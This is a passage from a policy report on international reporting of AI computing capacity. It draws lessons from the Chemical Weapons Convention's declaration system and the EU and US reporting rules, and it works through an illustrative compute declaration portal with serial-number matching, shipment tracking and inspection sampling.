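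Other proposals set the limit higher. Among those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one by Miotti and colleagues would start regulating clusters at the speed of about 100 H100s, and one by Aguirre at about 1,000. The threshold greatly affects the number of declarations. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and between 10,000 and 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Many of these sites have no AI chips, and the estimate for the larger ones probably misses some in China. Still, a high threshold might produce fewer entries than the 5,502 chemical facilities in the OPCW's records, while a low one could produce several times as many.

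### What the proposals take from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The draft treaty bases its challenge inspections on the Convention's rules, which let one country request an inspection of a site in another. It also cites the Convention as a precedent for banning transfers and for passing national laws that bind private companies, such as the American law of 1998.

The draft supports its chip register by citing the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that governments declared under Article III. Its discussion of the register does not mention the yearly Article VI declarations, which are a closer match because most AI chips, like most declared chemicals, belong to companies that use them for ordinary business.

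Nuclear agreements have had more influence on the other proposals. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Belfield also takes the IAEA as a model, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest either the IAEA or Intelsat, a satellite organisation. The IAEA has long experience of accounting for dangerous material, but the OPCW's experience may be more useful for the narrower question of how roughly 100 governments can collect figures from thousands of private sites and submit them.

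### The European Union's data-centre database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted in September 2023, created the closest working example. Its reporting rules apply to data centres whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 500 H100s. EUDCA, an industry association, says on its web page *Energy Efficiency Directive* that operators report on energy and sustainability, computing equipment and data traffic. They file once a year, directly to a European database or through a national platform. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year.

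About 770 data centres reported in the first round. This was roughly 36 per cent of the 2,000 or more that should have done so, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

Governments were to blame for much of the shortfall. The European Commission introduced the database to users on 6 September 2024, nine days before the deadline. Operators needed reference numbers before they could file, and national governments had not yet set up a way to issue them, as Dietrich (2024) reported in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*. At the end of January 2025, 21 of the EU's 27 countries still lacked the necessary national laws. Three had not appointed a representative, so their operators could not file, according to Dietrich (2025) in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*.

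Many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The Netherlands is a good test of how much this matters because it already had a national law when the database opened.

The number of Dutch data centres that reported rose from 80 in 2024 to 104 in 2025, but estimates of the country's total range from 184 to 289, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). That implies that between 36 and 57 per cent reported in 2025, though the true share could be higher because the estimates may include sites too small to report. Of the centres that reported, 27 per cent left out their energy use, and these centres accounted for almost half of the reported floor space. A national law was evidently not enough to produce complete data within two years.

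The European Commission has to keep each data centre's figures confidential, as the Uptime Institute (2025) noted in comments on the process, and it publishes totals on an online dashboard. This protects operators but makes it hard for outsiders to spot a missing site or an implausible figure.

The database would be only a rough guide to AI computing capacity. A site's power use limits how many AI chips it could run, but a 10-megawatt data centre might be storing files or hosting websites. To turn the database into a compute register, the EU would have to ask operators for the type and number of their AI chips. Operators should find those figures easier to supply than some energy data, because they have bought the chips and can count them.

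### Reporting rules in the United States

The United States began with training runs. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to tell the government about any run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The limit was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Developers also had to describe their cybersecurity and how they managed risks, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

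In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American companies' chemical declarations, proposed a rule that would have made companies' reporting on large AI training runs and large computing clusters a regular quarterly requirement. In January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based.

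Export controls are another way to collect similar information, because a government that licenses chip sales can require buyers to report on the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and attached security and reporting conditions to some exports. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a later draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

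Even if these rules had survived, they would have given information to one government, not to an international body. Their end also shows how quickly a reporting duty can disappear when it depends on one administration's policy.

### No international duty so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no international duty to declare AI computing capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that international proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

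Two later agreements do not seem to have changed this. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The standards are voluntary, and the agreement is between one government and private companies.

In November, officials from ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. The signatories include the United States, Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The agreement's stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology, not to have countries declare what they own.

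Voluntary disclosure may therefore be a more realistic starting point than a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route in which the United States and China would first make limited declarations of their AI hardware. The two countries would later exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the hardware used and the data centres' location and capacity. Other countries could then volunteer simpler figures, such as their number of large data centres, in a standard format.

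## Reasoning by analogy: a compute declaration portal worked through

No compute declaration portal exists to study, so the next best test is to design one and see which of the OPCW's lessons apply. The agreement below is imaginary, and all its dates, quantities and deadlines are illustrative.

Suppose 40 governments agree in 2028 to tell one another how much AI computing capacity they hold. The agreement does not limit anyone's chips. It sets up a small international office, the registry, to receive declarations and send inspectors. It has four rules:

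- A government declares every site with at least 1,000 AI chips and lists each chip's serial number.
- It counts the chips on the last day of each quarter and files within 30 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before 1,000 or more new chips arrive at a site.
- When 1,000 or more chips cross a border, the exporting government reports their serial numbers as they leave, and the importing government reports them in its next declaration.

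The site in the example is a data centre in country B, which buys its chips from country A.

| Date in 2028 (illustrative) | What B files | Chips at the site (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | First declaration, for 31 March | 30,000 |
| 11 June | Notice of an expansion | 30,000, with 20,000 more on order |
| 20 July | Declaration for 30 June | 47,500 |
| 9 August | Correction to the July declaration | 48,500 |
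| 20 October | Declaration for 30 September | 50,000 |

### The first declaration

The company that runs the data centre keeps an inventory of its 30,000 chips. It sends the list to B's national office, which checks it and files it with the registry.

The members should agree on a file format before anyone writes software, because the registry's computers can't read the list without one. Each line could hold a serial number, a chip model, a site code and an arrival date. The OPCW also started with the format. By its 2000 workshop, it had already revised the format in response to governments' comments, and the participants wanted the software to stay compatible as the format changed (OPCW, 2000). The early electronic declarations still needed small adjustments, so the registry should test its format on real inventories before the first deadline.

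Chip makers keep bringing out new models, but 40 governments may take years to agree on a change. The members could agree on a fixed layout and keep the models in a separate code list, which the registry could update without their approval.

Country B has one declarable site and two officials, so it uses a free program from the registry. Country A has dozens of sites and its own national database, so it only has to export a file in the common format. The OPCW's experience supports allowing both methods, since most governments that filed electronically did so with EDNA, while a handful kept their own software.

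Free software would probably add few chips to the registry, because the countries that hold most of them can afford their own software. But small countries also import and resell chips, and their records are needed to check everyone else's.

B's official then has to send the file. EDNA's users had to send their files to The Hague on CDs for more than five years, until SIX opened. A compute portal should launch with its secure channel ready, after audits and a pilot like those the OPCW ran for SIX.

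Waiting for a secure channel could delay the whole agreement. The registry could avoid much of the delay by building the channel before the declaration software, the reverse of the OPCW's order. SIX accepts any type of file, and a channel like it could carry a plain spreadsheet in the agreed layout until the software was ready.

The free program checks the file before B's official sends it. It counts the lines, so nobody can type 3,000 instead of 30,000. It also rejects a serial number that appears twice. After the upload, the registry can check for chips that another government has already declared at a different site, which B's software cannot do.

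The OPCW's experience is weak evidence that checks at entry work, because there are no published figures on whether EDNA's warnings reduced errors. A compute portal's checks would probably work better, because a list of unique numbers gives them more to compare, but they would still accept an otherwise correct file that left out a whole room of chips.

B's two officials also need training. The OPCW has a course that covers EDIS, SIX and the harder question of which activities a government must declare, according to an OPCW course announcement. Combining these subjects is sensible because an official who can use the program well may still not know that a site must be declared. The OPCW also gives virtual training on request, which suits an office that cannot spare anyone for a week in The Hague.

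Training has a mixed record. Visits to National Authorities seem to have helped governments join SIX, but the later EDNA courses brought in few new users. Officials also change jobs, so written guidance matters as much as courses. In May 2025 the OPCW planned to publish a graphic explaining SIX, with answers to common questions, later that year. A year later the OPCW was still preparing it and planned to publish it in late 2026. A new registry should finish such guidance before it opens, because more urgent work will usually take priority afterwards.

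### An expansion and a failed upload

In May the company orders 20,000 more chips, which it expects on 25 June. B therefore has to give notice by 11 June.

Under OPCW rules, a new OCPF can go undeclared for up to 15 months, whereas a government has to report additional plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites before the activity starts. To avoid that gap, the compute agreement requires advance notice of every large expansion. Deliveries often slip, so many notices will turn out to be wrong. The registry should treat them as forecasts and let officials change a date without filing a formal correction.

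B has to send the notice through the portal because the agreement makes electronic filing compulsory and treats the electronic file as the only official version. The OPCW made both EDNA and SIX optional. States still submit only about half of the annual declarations on past activities through SIX, and OPCW staff have to check some electronic files against paper copies.

This evidence shows the drawbacks of making electronic filing optional, but it does not show that requiring it would work. Reporting to the European Union's data-centre database was compulsory, yet most data centres missed the first round. A mandate might also exclude a government whose law requires a signed document. A reasonable compromise would be to require electronic filing only from governments with more than 10,000 chips (again an illustrative figure) and let the others file on paper for the first two years.

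At 10 p.m. on 11 June, B's official tries to upload the notice, but the portal fails. Such failures would matter a good deal if officials filed at the last moment, as many SIX users do.

The official can still prove that the notice was ready by using a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different code. The official emails the code to the registry before midnight and uploads the file the next morning. If the file produces the same code, the official must have finished it in time. The code does not reveal the file's contents, provided that the official first adds a long random number to the file so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess against the code.

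The registry dates the notice 11 June and sends one receipt for the upload and another once staff have opened the file. The rule for failures should be in the agreement itself, so that the registry cannot drop it when it rewrites its terms of use, as the OPCW rewrote those for SIX in 2025. A government that was simply late might blame the portal, but it could not produce a code for an unfinished file before the deadline. If the portal stayed down for days, governments could deliver encrypted disks through their embassies.

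### 20,000 chips sent, 17,500 received

A reports that 20,000 chips left for B on 12 June. B's declaration for 30 June lists only 17,500 of them as received.

If these were tonnes of a chemical, the registry would know only that 2,500 were missing. It would write to both governments, and officials would search customs records and call companies. At the OPCW, the two governments' declarations do not match for about seven in ten of the larger transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals.

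With serial numbers, a computer can compare the two lists and find the 2,500 chips on A's list but not on B's. A's shipping records show that 1,500 of them were in a container that landed on 3 July, three days after the count. The company in B searches for the other 1,000 numbers and finds the chips in a storeroom. Both governments were right about the first group, and B has to correct its declaration for the second.

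Comparing serial numbers would also catch errors that don't affect the totals. Suppose B had listed 20,000 chips as received, but 500 of them were older chips already at the site. The totals would agree even though 500 new chips were missing, but the serial numbers on the two lists would not match. Chip declarations would also avoid several causes of mismatches in chemical declarations, because chips can't be diluted or declared as separate ingredients.

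The rule that governments report each large shipment follows the OPCW's practice for Schedule 1 chemicals, where both sides declared 28 of 29 transfers in 2023. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter and would have both countries coordinate each international transfer with the treaty body, including its route, custody and receipt. A compute portal would have far more shipments to track, so both sides would probably declare a smaller share of them.

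To resolve the mismatch, the registry has to tell B which serial numbers A reported. Unlike the terms for SIX, the compute agreement should allow this from the start, but only for shipments between the two governments concerned.

#### Resale, transit and cloud rental

Resale makes matching harder. Suppose a dealer in B had bought 1,000 of the chips and sent them on to country C. A would report an export to B, but the chips would never appear at a site there. A chip may also be made in one country, put into a server in another and sold by a company in a third, so governments need to agree which of them counts as the exporter.

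The compute agreement could copy the OPCW's rule for identifying the exporter. Under OPCW guidance (2024), the exporter is the country that dispatches the chemical, even if another country made it. The same guidance warns that customs offices, invoicing agents and trading companies may use other definitions. The OPCW's definitions of import and export, quoted on a WTO page, cover physical movement between territories and exclude goods in transit.

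Common definitions are necessary but evidently not enough. In its 2008 decision, the OPCW said that uniform reporting would help reduce discrepancies, yet they remain common. The registry could add a rule that the OPCW cannot apply to bulk chemicals. If a chip leaves A and does not appear at a declared site within 60 days, the registry would ask the last government known to have held it about its whereabouts.

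This works only while the chip stays among the 40 members. If C is outside the agreement, nobody there will report the chip's arrival. The OPCW has the same gap on a small scale. It reported that, for 2023, seven States Parties declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three countries outside the Convention.

Smugglers exploit such gaps. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls, although the figure is very uncertain. A dishonest dealer in a transit country could also claim to hold chips that had already moved on. The two governments' lists would match, and only a visit would show that the chips were gone.

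Cloud rental is harder still because no chip moves. A company in C could rent all 50,000 chips in the data centre over the internet. The declarations from A and B would be accurate, but the user would be in a third country. Researchers already face this problem. Epoch AI's totals for Chinese companies, for example, leave out the capacity they rent abroad.

The agreement could require B to name any customer that rents more than 5,000 chips for over a month. But cloud companies would see their customer lists as commercial secrets, and the named customer might be renting the chips to someone else. It would be better to put customers in a separate declaration, so that a dispute about them would not delay the count of chips.

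### The correction

The company in B took its July list from monitoring software that records only running chips, so it missed the 1,000 spares still in their boxes. On 9 August B adds them and explains the omission. The 1,500 chips that arrived in July need no correction, because they will appear in the next quarterly declaration.

Declarations have to include spare and broken chips. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a defective or surplus chip counts as a working one until the treaty body has certified its destruction. Otherwise a government could write off 1,000 working chips on paper and move them to a secret site.

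The registry keeps both versions of B's declaration, with their dates. The agreement could also rule out penalties for mistakes that a government corrects within 60 days, since a company that fears punishment may prefer to say nothing. But a cheat could use the same rule to declare hidden chips just before inspectors found them. With a full history, inspectors could at least see whether a government corrected its declaration before or after they started asking questions.

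All of this depends on the registry's database, which need not be large. With one 100-character line per chip, a list of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips would take about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The expensive parts are security and the people who maintain the system. The OPCW's rebuild of the VIS, for example, stalled after staff changes.

More than one programmer should therefore understand each part of the system. The members should also pay for maintenance every year, even though some governments would rather spend the money on inspectors, who can find things that no database contains. Those governments would have a point, since the OPCW has kept working with its ageing software, but chip matching would depend on the database much more than chemical inspections do, and inspectors would need its lists before they could check anything.

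### Where the comparison is weakest

#### A few countries hold most of the chips

The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power and China about 15 per cent, according to a chart by the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI and Federal Reserve figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also uses Epoch AI data, measures capacity by electrical power and puts China's share at around 11 per cent. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

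In the imagined agreement, 38 of the 40 governments could file on time and still cover only 10 to 15 per cent of the chips. If only the United States and China filed, the filing rate would be 5 per cent, but the declarations might cover almost 90 per cent of capacity. The OPCW's figures for electronic filing show a similar but smaller gap. A compute registry should therefore publish the share of chips covered and treat the share of governments that file as secondary.

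These estimates are only a rough guide to what each government would file. Epoch AI points out that a company based in one country may build data centres in another. Under the imagined agreement, the host country declares the site, so some American-owned chips would appear in other countries' declarations.

The registry could check national totals against outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an open database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are. If B declared 50,000 chips but seemed to have imported 200,000, the registry would have good reason to ask about the other 150,000.

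#### Data centres change too fast for a yearly declaration

The world's AI computing power is doubling every seven months, according to *Who Owns the Future?*, a website by Visuals for Humans. The site compiles other groups' figures, so it is a weak source for an exact rate, but the rate is useful for comparing timetables. The table assumes that growth is steady and that every government files at the deadline.

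| Timetable | Age of the latest count just before the next deadline | Share of current capacity in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, due after 3 months (as at the OPCW) | 15 months | 23% |
| Quarterly, due after 30 days | 4 months | 67% |
| Monthly, due after 10 days | About 6 weeks | 88% |

If the register followed the OPCW's timetable, it would at times miss more than three-quarters of the world's computing capacity. Quarterly declarations would miss much less, and notices of expansions would capture some of the rest.

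Filing four times a year may be realistic, even though many chemical declarations arrive late. A data centre company can usually export a list of its chips from its own records, which is easier than working out how much a chemical plant produced. The main burden would fall on national offices, which is another reason to spare those with very few chips.

#### A central register would attract spies

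The register would list the locations of the world's most valuable computers in one place. Russian military intelligence targeted the OPCW in 2018, and the register would probably be a more attractive target.

There is a precedent for sharing such information. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union had a classified agreement under the 1991 START I treaty for exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. But that agreement involved two governments, and the imagined one has 40. The OPCW sends redacted copies of declarations to dozens of governments, and each copy adds to the risk of theft.

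The registry could send members only national totals and keep exact addresses in separately encrypted files that two staff members have to open together. Governments might object that they cannot check declarations they are not allowed to see. Letting them ask about a particular building would partly solve this. If A's satellites spotted a large new data centre in C, A could ask whether C had declared it, and the registry would answer yes or no.

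#### Rivals may not trust the software

The United States and China might each refuse to install a program that the other could have tampered with. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about security features built into chips. These features would be useful only if each side trusted that the other had not added a secret way in.

SIX would be a poor model here. Its terms forbid users to reverse-engineer the software and state that some components are not fully under the Secretariat's control (OPCW, 2025). The 2000 specification for the declaration software was better suited to rivals. It called for freely distributed source code and a digital signature on the program, so that users could inspect the code and confirm that nobody had altered their copy.

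If the registry published its file format, a government that distrusted the registry's program could write its own. It could prepare and encrypt the declaration on a computer with no internet connection, then move only the encrypted file to the portal. The common format is therefore more important to rival governments than the free software. They would still have to trust the registry's staff and computers, which would read the decrypted files, and they would probably argue about which country should host the registry.

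#### Electronic filing does not make a declaration true

A secure portal can still carry a false declaration, but inspectors can test part of the declaration by checking a random sample of serial numbers, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Suppose B had secretly moved 1,000 of its 48,500 declared chips to another building. An inspector who looked for 150 randomly chosen declared chips would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

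But sampling the declared chips cannot reveal 1,000 chips that B never declared. Inspectors may also be unable to travel. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. For most sites in those years, the Secretariat had little new information except what governments told it.

Chips have an advantage over chemicals here. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. If the manufacturers reported every serial number, the registry could compare those numbers with the declarations and list the chips that nobody had declared. The OPCW has no such list for chemicals, so it has much more trouble noticing when a government leaves out a plant.

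At first, the list would include many harmless entries, such as chips at sites too small to declare. It would also miss chips that left the factory before reporting began, and it would depend on the few countries that make advanced chips. Even so, it could give inspectors a place to start.

### Which lessons carry over

The OPCW's lessons about delivering and reading files apply best to a compute declaration portal, because they depend little on what the files describe. Its experience is less useful for deciding how often governments should file and how to measure success.

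| Lesson or practice | Strength of the OPCW evidence | Use for a compute portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a file format first | Good | High, especially for rivals that want to write their own software |
| Offer free software | Good for electronic filing, weak for fewer errors | Moderate: helps small offices but adds few chips |
| Have a secure channel at launch | Good | High |
| Make electronic filing compulsory | Indirect, since the OPCW never tried it | Probably high for countries with many chips |
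| Give dated receipts and plan for failures | Fair | High |
| Check data at entry | Weak | Higher than for chemicals, because of serial numbers |
| Report each large shipment | Fair, but from only 29 transfers | High, except for cloud rental |
| Pay to maintain the database | Fair: a long delay but no reported failure | High |
| Train small offices | Mixed | Moderate: mainly helps with matching shipments |
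| Declare once a year | Adequate for chemicals | Low |
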